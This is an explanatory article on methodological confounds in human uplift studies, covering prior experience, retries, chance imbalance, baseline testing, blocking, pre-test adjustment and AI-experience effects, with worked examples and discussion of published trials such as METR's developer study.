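# Confounds in comparing AI-assisted and unassisted human performance: prior experience, retries and control contamination

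## What a comparison with and without AI measures

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the model (the AI group), have the rest do the same task without it (the control group), and compare the results. Uplift is the difference in performance that access to the model causes, relative to a stated alternative such as the internet alone.

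AI developers use such studies to judge whether a model would make dangerous work easier. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, Anthropic to identifying models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google to tracking help with high-impact cyberattacks. Other researchers run the same kind of trial to measure productivity. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) draws on randomised trials of coding assistants, software that writes up doctors' consultations, and models that support clinical decisions.

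### One person, two possible results

Suppose a participant scores 50 out of 100 with the model. To measure the model's effect on her score, a researcher would also need the score she would have got without it, on the same day and with the same knowledge. Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes, written Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it. Her uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 20 points if she would have scored 30 without the model. But she does the task only once, under one condition, so the researcher can observe only one of the two scores.

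Having a participant do the same task twice, first without AI and then with it, does not show how she would have done on either occasion under the other condition. If she fails on Monday without AI and succeeds on Tuesday with it, Monday's practice may have helped. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the similar example of a headache that persists without aspirin and later goes away with it. The headache might have gone away anyway, so Ding treats the person before and the person after as two separate units, each with one result that nobody saw.

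Researchers therefore settle for the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study. That average can be positive even when some participants do worse with the model than they would have alone.

### Why random assignment works

Suppose a trial has four participants, and suppose, as never happens, that both potential outcomes are visible for each.

| Participant | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Uplift |
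|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| D | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The true average uplift is 10 points. Suppose a researcher who cannot see this table draws two of the four at random for the AI group and leaves the other two as controls. Across the six possible draws, the AI group's average minus the control group's average is −30, −5, 5, 15, 25 or 50. The mean of these six differences is also 10. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because its average over all possible assignments equals the true value.

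The general proof, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, is short. Let n people take part and let n₁ of them go into the AI group at random. Each person then has the same chance, n₁/n, of being in it. Write Zᵢ = 1 if person i is in the AI group and 0 otherwise. The expected average of the AI group is

E[(1/n₁) Σ Zᵢ Yᵢ(1)] = (1/n₁) Σ (n₁/n) Yᵢ(1) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1),

which is the average result that all n participants would have had with the model. The same step for the control group gives the average that all n would have had without it, and subtracting one from the other leaves the average uplift. Nothing in the argument requires the model to help everyone equally, or the researcher to know what makes a person good at the task.

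Whether a comparison of two groups measures the effect of a treatment depends on how people get into the groups. Ding shows this with a simulation of 500 patients and a treatment that does slight harm on average (an effect of about −0.5). If a doctor somehow knows whom the treatment helps and gives it only to them, the treated patients do 2.17 better than the untreated. When a coin toss decides who is treated, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Programmers who use an AI assistant only for the jobs where it helps them are selecting as the first doctor does, so a comparison of their assisted and unassisted work will overstate the assistant's benefit.

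The proof also requires two assumptions about the potential outcomes. The first is that a participant's result depends on her own assignment and not on anyone else's. The second is that "with the model" means the same treatment for every participant. If the provider updates the model halfway through the study, early and late participants receive different treatments under the same label.

Unbiased does not mean close. None of the six draws gives the right answer of 10, and one of them suggests that the model does serious damage. Neyman's theorem also gives the spread of the estimate:

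variance = S²(1)/n₁ + S²(0)/n₀ − S²(τ)/n

Here S²(1) and S²(0) measure how much people's scores vary with and without AI, S²(τ) measures how much uplift varies from person to person, and n₀ is the size of the control group. The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, which for the four-person trial is about 25 points, two and a half times the effect. Larger groups reduce the standard deviation, and so does recruiting people with similar scores.

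The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think many users of trials miss this. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they dispute the claim, in a manual from the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank, that randomisation has eliminated every other factor that could plausibly explain the result. They argue that this is false because randomisation balances those factors over many imaginary repetitions of a trial, but not necessarily in the one that took place. They add that even a precise estimate holds only for the people in the trial, who are often just the people willing to take part.

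### Four problems that go by the name of confounding

Researchers use "confounding" for several problems that need different solutions. Strictly, a confound is a factor other than the AI model that differs between the groups and affects the result.

A systematic difference between the groups arises when people are not assigned to them at random. Ding analyses two data sets from LaLonde's research on a job-training programme. In the non-randomised data, people who had the training earned about $8,500 less in 1978 than people who had not. In the randomised data, they earned about $1,800 more. Adjusting the non-randomised data for everything recorded about the participants changes the estimate to a gain of roughly $1,070, so most of the apparent harm came from differences in who took the training. A firm that compares staff who chose to use AI with staff who did not runs the same risk, and a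 larger sample will not reduce it.

Even when randomisation is done properly, the groups can differ by chance. In the four-person trial, if A and B are drawn for the AI group, the two weakest participants work with the model and the two strongest work without it, and the result is −30. Deaton and Cartwright note that epidemiologists call this chance imbalance "random confounding". A larger sample reduces it, as does blocking, which means grouping similar participants first and randomising within each group.

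Interference is any effect that one participant's assignment or actions have on another's result. For example, a control participant might overhear how her neighbour's chatbot got past a difficult step, copy it, and score higher. Her score then no longer measures Y(0), and the uplift looks smaller than it is. This can happen even if the groups were perfectly matched at the start.

The last of the four concerns the estimand rather than the groups. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, defined by who is measured, on which task, over how many attempts, and what counts as success. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, in *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), want researchers to state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model before they choose a method. Without that statement, readers can take a sound result as the answer to a different question. *Learning behavior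 accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a trial that randomised university students to study Python or game theory with or without GPT. All of them then took the exam without GPT. The exam scores measure what students had learned, and a reader who takes them as a measure of what students can do with GPT has mistaken the estimand. A tool could plausibly raise assisted performance while lowering learning.

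The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines offer a template for a precise claim, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access that researchers assigned, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the alternative it was compared with, and the period. If some people who are assigned access don't use the model, the effect of having access differs from the effect of using it.

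Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A rise in success from 5% to 10% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, though the differences are 5 and 40 percentage points. When no control participant succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that the model has given people a capability they lacked. In a small study, chance alone can easily trigger this warning. If people without AI each have a 10% chance of success, a control group of ten will contain no successes about 35% of the time.

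### The control group sets the question

Suppose the same people would average 20 points on a task with no tools, 45 with the internet, 60 with the internet and an AI model, and 70 with the internet and a human tutor. The uplift from AI is then 40, 15 or −10 points, depending on the control group, and all three figures are correct. The first includes everything a search engine would have supplied. The second isolates what the model adds to the internet, which is usually what a developer worried about misuse wants to know. The third compares the model with a human tutor, and the model can still be useful if this value is negative.

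What a comparison measures depends as much on the rules for each group as on the groups' labels. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial with an internet-only control group. The researchers blocked that group's access to all known tools that use large language models, including the AI summaries on search pages. Control participants could read forums and social media but could not post there or use email or messaging to ask for help. The AI group had the internet, the models and some training in how to use them. The difference between the groups is therefore the combined effect of the models and the training on people who have the internet but cannot ask anyone else for help.

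*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a trial whose control group sounds similar to the one in the biology trial but provides a different baseline. Participants studied how language models work. The control group could use any resource except language models: textbooks, YouTube, online articles, other people. The basic AI group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. A difference of zero would therefore mean that a free chatbot had done as well as all the other resources together, whereas in the biology trial it would mean that the models and the training had added nothing.

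The realistic alternative also changes over time. An expert quoted in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers had autocomplete and other aids before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any measured benefit is relative to those aids. As AI spreads into ordinary software, a control group without any AI resembles fewer real people. But if each new model is compared only with its predecessor, each improvement may look small even as the total grows large. Another expert quoted in the paper calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

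### Participants know which group they are in

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, whereas a drug trial can give the control group a sugar pill so that neither patients nor doctors know who has the real drug. The results of people given the chatbot therefore reflect both the model and their beliefs about it. Psychologists call the influence of such beliefs an expectancy effect. These participants may work harder because the tool is new and interesting, or put in less effort because they expect it to do the job. A control participant who signed up hoping to use AI may lose motivation.

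Researchers can reduce some sources of bias, although participants will still know which group they are in. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend that graders score work without knowing which group produced it, with identifying data removed and the order shuffled. They also recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the benefits of a better screen layout are not attributed to the model.

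How much participants' expectations matter depends on the estimand. If a hospital plans to give its doctors an AI tool, those doctors will know they have it, so the effect of their expectations belongs in the estimate. But that effect is a confound for anyone who wants to attribute the gain to the model's abilities, or to compare it with the gain in another study whose instructions raised different expectations. Paskov and colleagues let the researcher choose whether to include the effect, which seems right as long as the researcher states the choice openly.

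### What people who run these studies find difficult

Much of the practical knowledge about uplift studies is never published because of security rules or commercial secrecy, so in July and August 2025 Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials, and three will probably never be published. Six dealt mainly with biology, the most common subject, and seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse.

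The interviewers grouped the difficulties by the kind of validity they threaten. Internal validity is the extent to which access to the model caused the difference between the groups in the study. External validity is the extent to which the effect would hold for other people, tasks, models and times. Construct validity is the extent to which the treatment, the control condition and the measurements represent what the researchers intend them to represent.

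| Difficulty | What can go wrong | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | The task covers one route to a goal, and finding no uplift there leaves other routes untested | Construct |
| Choice of control | The control group does not represent the relevant alternative | Construct |
| Changing models | An update or new safety filter alters the treatment mid-study | Construct, internal |
| Interference and contamination | AI help reaches the control group through other people or through forbidden use | Internal |
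| Uneven skill with AI | Some participants get far more out of the same model | Internal, external |
| Expectancy effects | Beliefs about AI change how people perform | Internal, external |
| Recruitment | The available participants differ from the people of interest | External |
| Thin documentation | Readers cannot tell what participants did or for how long | External |
| Results across models and time | The finding concerns one model and one moment | External |

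Most of these problems existed in experiments before AI. The interviewers rated only one, changes to the models, as specific to AI systems of this kind. One expert planning a cybersecurity study had seen a model refuse more requests after an update, while the earlier version became unavailable. Over a three-month study, that would amount to "comparing apples and oranges". If the model changes for everyone at the same time, the two groups remain comparable, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product.

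Design choices that improve one kind of validity often weaken another. A short task in a locked room keeps AI away from the control group but resembles few people's actual work. Months of ordinary use are more realistic, but participants can share tips. One expert also complained that people conflate how well users can exploit a model today with how well they will exploit it after years of practice. A trial measures what users can do today, although safety decisions often depend on what they will be able to do later.

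The interviews show what practitioners worry about but cannot show how often each worry has spoiled a result. Of the 53 people approached, 16 agreed to talk. Nearly all of them worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company.

### Why many of the studies are small

The 16 studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Split evenly into two groups, the median study would have 55 people in each. Published studies of harmful tasks are often much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list one from Anthropic with 24 participants in groups of eight, another with 30 in groups of ten, and one from OpenAI with 100 in groups of 25. Four of the nine entries in their list give no sample size.

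Cost is a large part of why researchers study stand-ins instead of the people of most interest. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. In biosecurity and cybersecurity, researchers also use stand-ins because few people have the right specialised training and actual attackers will not volunteer. Long tasks add to the cost. The schedule that Hong and colleagues set, four hours a day, five days a week for eight weeks, comes to 160 laboratory hours for each participant. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a team that spends a year recruiting may finish with a careful estimate for a model that few people still use.

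When groups are very small, even a perfect result, in which every AI user outperforms everyone in the control group, proves little. There are 20 ways to assign six people to an AI group and a control group of three each, so if the model made no difference, the three best performers would still end up in the AI group one time in 20. This is much less likely to happen by chance with groups of eight or ten, but in a group of eight, a single participant who has done the task before counts for an eighth of the group's average.

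## Prior experience with the task

Some participants in an uplift study already know how to do parts of the task. In a small trial, chance can easily put most of them in one group. That group will then tend to do better whether or not the model helps.

### Two experienced people among ten

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns ten people, two of them with relevant experience, to an AI group and a control group of five each. Experienced people succeed at the task 80% of the time and novices 20%, with or without the model.

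There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten people for the AI group. Both experienced people are in the AI group in 56 of them and in the control group in another 56, so the chance that they end up together is 112/252, or about 44%. The group with both has an expected success rate of (2 × 80% + 3 × 20%)/5, which is coincidentally also 44%. The other group, all novices, has an expected rate of 20%.

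A useless model can therefore seem to add 24 percentage points. If both experienced people are in the AI group, that group will record more successes than the control group about 72% of the time. The ratio of 44% to 20% is an uplift of 2.2. The table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. There is no evidence that chance imbalance produced those two ratios, but it can produce ratios of that size.

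The estimate is still unbiased, because random assignment helps the AI group by 24 points in 22% of assignments and hurts it by 24 points in another 22%. But a single trial can be badly wrong. With ten people, the standard deviation of the error from uneven experience alone is 16 points. With 100 people, of whom 20 have experience, it is about 5.

A properly calculated margin of error already allows for unlucky draws, and with five people per group it is very wide. Under Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small tables of successes and failures, a difference is significant only if the groups score at least as far apart as 4 to 0 or 5 to 1. But the margin covers all 252 possible assignments together. Once the researcher learns that both experienced people went into the AI group, she knows in which direction her own trial is probably wrong, and it would be odd to ignore that.

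### Should researchers test the groups for differences?

Many researchers respond to this worry with a baseline test, which checks whether the groups' characteristics differed significantly at the start of the trial. The test gives a p-value for each characteristic, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If every p-value is above 5%, they describe the groups as comparable.

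In *Testing for baseline differences in randomized controlled trials*, De Boer, Waterlander and colleagues (2015) reject the two usual arguments for such tests, which are that they show whether the randomisation worked and that they identify the differences for which the analysis should adjust. Reviewers and editors had nevertheless pressed them into adding such tests to four of their own papers on supermarket prices.

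The first argument is illogical because, if a researcher assigned people at random, any difference between the groups arose by chance, and there is no reason to test whether it did. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* quotes Douglas Altman, a medical statistician, who called the procedure "clearly absurd" in 1985. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, advises against it. Researchers can also expect a few significant differences by chance. In one of their supermarket trials, de Boer and colleagues tested twelve characteristics and found one significant difference. If the twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce exactly one about 34% of the time.

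The second argument is more serious for small uplift studies. In the ten-person example, Fisher's exact test for a difference in experience gives a p-value of 112/252, or 0.44, even when both experienced people are in the same group, so no assignment could produce a significant result. A researcher who relied on the test would declare the groups comparable and leave a 24-point error uncorrected.

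The size of that error depends on how far the groups differ in a characteristic and how strongly the characteristic predicts the result. In the example, the groups differ by 40 percentage points in their share of experienced people, and experience adds 60 points to the chance of success, so the error is 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points. If all the left-handed participants landed in one group and handedness had no bearing on the task, the error from handedness would be zero, even if a test of the imbalance gave a very small p-value.

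De Boer and colleagues' own data show how adjusting only for significant baseline differences can mislead. In their trial in a real supermarket, no baseline difference was significant. Without adjustment, a 50% discount on fruit and vegetables seemed to raise purchases by 2,386 grams per fortnight after one month (p = 0.04), but once the researchers adjusted for characteristics they had chosen in advance, the increase was 1,295 grams (p = 0.28). In a web-based trial, only education differed significantly at baseline, and adjusting for it alone gave a non-significant increase of 571 grams. Adjusting for the full list gave a significant increase of 984 grams.

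Adjusting for baseline imbalances often changes results little. De Boer and colleagues cite a review of 50 trials published in leading medical journals in 1997, in which adjusted and unadjusted results hardly differed. They expect larger changes in smaller trials, where tests can miss large imbalances. That would apply to uplift studies with only eight or ten people per group.

Baseline tests are reasonable when someone doubts that chance determined who is in each group. A recruiter who can guess the next assignment may steer promising people towards the AI group, and *Significance Testing for Differences Between Baseline Variables Versus the I2 Test* uses simulations to study how well baseline tests detect this. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* covers trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools. People may join these trials after they know which treatment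 their group will get, so a difference between the participants may not be due to chance.

Researchers still routinely use these tests despite decades of advice against them. *Prevalence and implications of significance testing for baseline covariate imbalance* found them in about one in four late-stage cancer trials, and *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy* found no decline in their use in trials of anaesthesia and pain treatment.

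### Screening and pre-tests

One remedy is to admit only people with similar skill. In the example, a researcher could turn away the two experienced people and randomise the eight novices, four to each group. Both groups would then have an expected success rate of 20%. She would lose a fifth of her sample, and her estimand would no longer cover experienced people. Paskov and colleagues heard from practitioners who had chosen a smaller, less representative sample to reduce the variation in results.

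A screening rule also needs a way to measure skill, and the easy ways are imprecise. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes GAMBiT, a project that required participants skilled enough to work their way through a realistic computer network for two days. The team screened 269 candidates to obtain 61 participants. They compared a professional certificate with a purpose-built capture-the-flag test, in which people solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. Certificate holders got further in the experiment than other participants. Test scores had a correlation of only 0.344 with later progress, though adding them to the certificate improved predictions.

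At GAMBiT's acceptance rate, a trial with 20 participants would need to screen about 88 people. The correlation was probably lower than it would have been among all 269 candidates, because screening had removed many of the weakest. Even so, a skills test designed for one experiment left most of the variation in that experiment unexplained.

Asking people about their experience takes little effort. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, checked how far such answers could be trusted in a study of reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. Half of their 48 participants described themselves as experts and half as novices. Without AI, the experts averaged 4.79 out of 8 for understanding and the novices 3.12. The labels therefore separated the groups on average, which supports using them to compare groups but doesn't make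 them a good measure of any one person's skill. This limitation matters more in small trials, because one mislabelled participant in a ten-person trial is a tenth of the sample.

A short scored test gives finer information than a label. IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes six multiple-choice knowledge questions of varying difficulty and three questions about past experience for a dataset on the behaviour of cyberattackers. Nine questions take only a few minutes, but six right-or-wrong answers give only seven possible scores. A longer test that resembles the task will usually predict performance better, but it takes more of the participants' time and gives them practice, so the trial no longer measures complete beginners.

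### Blocking and matched pairs

Blocking uses information about skill without excluding anyone. In the example, the researcher puts the two experienced people in one block and the eight novices in another. From these blocks, she randomly assigns one experienced person and four novices to each group. This rules out the 112 assignments that put both experienced people in the same group and leaves the other 140. Both groups have an expected success rate of 32%.

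Blocking improves precision the most, but the gain is modest. If the model has no effect, the standard deviation of the difference between the groups is about 30 points with ordinary randomisation, 28 points if the researcher excludes the two experienced people, and 25 points if she keeps them and blocks on experience. Balancing the groups does little for a trial of ten, because most of the remaining error comes from each person's luck on the day.

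Matching is blocking with two people per block. The researcher ranks people by skill, pairs neighbours, and tosses a coin to decide who in each pair uses the AI. Ten people form five pairs, which allow only 2⁵ = 32 assignments. Even if the AI user beats their partner in all five pairs, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, with probability 2/32, or 6.25%. With five pairs, a two-sided test based only on the random assignment therefore can't reach the conventional 5% threshold. Ten pairs allow 1,024 assignments, which is enough to reach it.

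Pairing also leaves less information for estimating how much results vary, because five pairs yield only five differences. The margin of error grows unless the members of each pair perform alike. If one person drops out, a paired analysis also loses their partner, which in a trial of ten means losing a fifth of the data.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used résumés and project records to sort 40 penetration testers into four levels of experience. Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired testers with similar backgrounds, taking experience with AI models into account where they had a choice, and randomly split each pair between the two groups. Each group had three testers at the top level, ten and six at the two middle levels, and one at the lowest.

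After eight hours the AI group averaged 66 points and the control group 27, and the AI user outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 10,000, so chance differences in skill cannot plausibly explain it. But the highest score in the study, 158, came from a control participant, who earned about 30% of that group's points. Yu and colleagues matched partners by experience level, but half of all the testers belonged to a single level, so partners could still differ considerably in skill. In a study with only three or four pairs, the top-scoring control participant could have reversed the result.

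Comparing each participant with themselves, with and without AI, gives the closest match and cancels out stable differences in ability. Basque and colleagues had each person analyse two programs, one with AI and one without, and randomised which program came with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people without scientific training alternate between working with and without AI on successive biology questions. This design needs two tasks of equal difficulty, and it risks carry-over, the effect of an earlier task or condition on later performance.

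### Adjusting for a pre-test

A researcher who has pre-test scores can also use them after the trial, to correct the comparison for whatever imbalance remains. The adjusted uplift is

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b(X̄₁ − X̄₀)

where Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average results of the AI group and the control group, X̄₁ and X̄₀ are their average pre-test scores, and b is the number of points by which results rise, within a group, for each extra point on the pre-test. Suppose the AI group scored 20 points higher than the control group on the task but had been 5 points ahead on the pre-test. If b is 2, the head start accounts for 10 of the 20 points, and the adjusted uplift is 10.

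Adjusting for the pre-test makes the estimate more precise even when the groups are balanced, because it removes variation that the pre-test predicts. If ρ is the correlation between the pre-test and the result, the variance of the estimate falls to roughly 1 − ρ² times its unadjusted value. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance to 0.51 times that value, which is almost as good as doubling the number of participants. GAMBiT's correlation of 0.344 would reduce it only to 0.88 times.

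Very small trials lose part of this gain because the researcher has to estimate b from the same few people. With N participants and one roughly bell-shaped pre-test score, the uncertainty in b multiplies the variance by about (N − 3)/(N − 4), which is 1.17 for ten people and 1.06 for twenty. With a pre-test no better than GAMBiT's, adjustment would leave a ten-person trial about 3% worse off than no adjustment. Each further characteristic increases this penalty, and adjusting for three in a ten-person trial multiplies the variance by 1.75 before counting any benefit from the adjustment.

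| | Ten people | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible p-value with matched pairs | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Correlation within pairs above which matching narrows the margin of error | about 0.31 | about 0.14 |
| Correlation with the result above which adjusting for one pre-test reduces the variance | about 0.38 | about 0.24 |

De Boer and colleagues want researchers to name the adjustment variables before the trial and to report both the adjusted and the unadjusted result. This is sound advice for uplift studies, because a team with ten participants and six recorded characteristics can produce dozens of different estimates and then unintentionally favour the one it prefers.

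Adjusting for prior experience also requires assuming that the model helps experts and novices equally, which a small trial can rarely check. If both experienced participants are in the AI group, the control group has no experienced participant to compare them with. Several studies give reason to doubt this assumption.

### Skill can change how much the model helps

Statisticians call a characteristic a moderator if the size of an effect depends on it. Skill can be a moderator even when the groups are balanced on it. Suppose a model adds 18 points to novices' success rate and 5 points to that of technically trained people. The average uplift will be 11.5 points in a trial with equal numbers of each, and 15.4 points in a trial with four novices to every technical participant. Both averages are correct, and they differ only because the trials had different mixes of participants.

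The figures of 18 and 5 come from the largest trial of this question in cybersecurity so far. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people in different skill tiers worked on security challenges. Half had no AI tools, and half had tools including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete attack.

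On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so they provide little evidence about who benefits. Most estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant in any tier, so Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for greater uplift among novices limited.

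That caution is right, because a difference between two uplifts is much harder to measure than a single uplift. Splitting a trial into two equal tiers halves the number of people behind each estimate, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds the two variances. The difference between the tiers' uplifts therefore has four times the variance of the overall uplift. If 157 people were split evenly between two tiers and about a fifth of them completed the chain, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 points, which is as large as the gap between 18 and 5.

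Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than speeding up every step equally. Safety filters held some participants back. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

In the trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. These ratios are weaker evidence than the completion rates because they compare only the people who finished. If AI lets some less able novices finish who otherwise wouldn't, the finishers in the AI group will be less able on average than those in the control group, so the two sets of finishers are not comparable despite random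 assignment.

Basque and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models such as GPT-4o. They divided each participant's understanding score by the minutes spent on the task. With AI, novices improved on this measure from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, or about 98% using unrounded figures (p = 0.03), while experts showed no significant change. Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided average as 0.06, which would make the gain far smaller. The researchers also tested the two groups separately and did not test the difference between the effects, so their results do not establish that AI affected novices and experts differently.

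A capture-the-flag competition run by the training company Hack The Box provides evidence in the opposite direction. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and found sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the competition cannot settle who benefits most from it. The result does suggest that the pattern may depend on the tool. A chatbot that explains the basics helps beginners most, whereas an agent that works through a problem by itself may be more helpful to users who can tell when it has gone wrong.

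Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. When an agent can finish a task for almost any user, success rates with AI approach 100% for every tier. Uplift then approaches the failure rate without AI, so novices gain more simply because they fail more often on their own.

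### What counts as a novice

If skill affects both the result and the size of the uplift, readers need a more precise description of participants' skill than "novice". Basque and colleagues' novices had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering. Zhang and colleagues used the word for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on self-reported backgrounds. Ten of their 57 novices came from fields such as English and philosophy. The other 47, who took on the coding tasks, had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists these 57 people and the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial under the same one-word description.

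A measured definition of experience uses a score instead of a label, for example "people who answered no more than two of six screening questions correctly". Researchers have to set the cut-off before they see the results, because in a trial of twenty people, moving it by one point can shift several of them into the other tier and change which tier seems to benefit.

The control group's results also show what people described as novices can do without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts this among the laboratory trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about how capable novices were. A later team can compare its control group with that one to see whether it has recruited the same kind of novice.

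## Prior experience with AI, and people who refuse to work without it

Skill at a task is different from skill at using AI. An expert programmer who is new to AI may tell the model too little about the job and then spend an hour repairing its output. Someone who uses AI every day usually gets more out of it, but may have come to rely on it so much that she works worse without it than she used to. AI experience can therefore improve results in the AI group and worsen them in the control group, and both effects increase the measured uplift.

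Suppose a programmer who has never used AI needs 10 hours for a certain kind of job. Her first job with an AI model takes 10.5 hours because she is still learning how to use it. After a year of daily use, she needs 6 hours with the model but would need 12 without it, because she is out of practice at working alone.

| Programmer's experience | Without AI | With AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
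| Has never used AI | 10 hours | 10.5 hours | +5% |
| Has used AI daily for a year | 12 hours | 6 hours | −50% |

A trial at the start of the year would show that the model slows the programmer down, and a trial at the end would show that the same model halves her working time. The early result understates how much the model can help people who have learned to use it, while the late result is inflated because she has become worse at working alone. If she would still need 10 hours had she never adopted AI, then AI saves her 4 hours per job, or 40%. The other 2 hours of the difference come from her loss of skill.

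In a small randomised trial, the result also depends on how the habitual users are split between the groups. Suppose half the participants are like the programmer before she used AI and half are like her a year later. With an even split, the AI group averages 8.25 hours and the control group 11, a saving of 25%. If all the habitual users are in the AI group, the saving is 40%, and if they are all in the control group, it is 12.5%. Blocking on AI experience prevents both of these uneven splits.

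### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known dispute about AI experience concerns a METR trial with only 16 participants, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The participants contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their own project for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

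Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in AI skill between developers could bias the comparison only slightly. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 completed tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, took two hours on average.

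The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for this increase.

A plain comparison of average times would have given 34% rather than 19%. By chance, the tasks in the AI condition were somewhat longer, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

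log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the forecast time without AI, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and ε is whatever the forecast fails to predict. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The interval only just excludes zero. METR considered playing down the slowdown and stressing that developers misjudge how much AI helps them, which it thought was the more robust finding. It reported the slowdown prominently because it trusted the measurement. But the interval does not account for how the effect varies between settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that this variation is as large as in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly give anything from 55% less time to 193% more,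 although a slowdown is still more likely than a speed-up.

### Did the developers know the tool well enough?

Of the developers, 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them live training in the basics and checked that they could prompt Cursor to edit their own code, accept the changes and undo them. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, argued in a blog post that this was too little. He suspected that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that the trial had mainly measured developers' performance while they were still learning.

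Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer made little difference. An unfamiliar editor did not seem to be the cause either, because developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.

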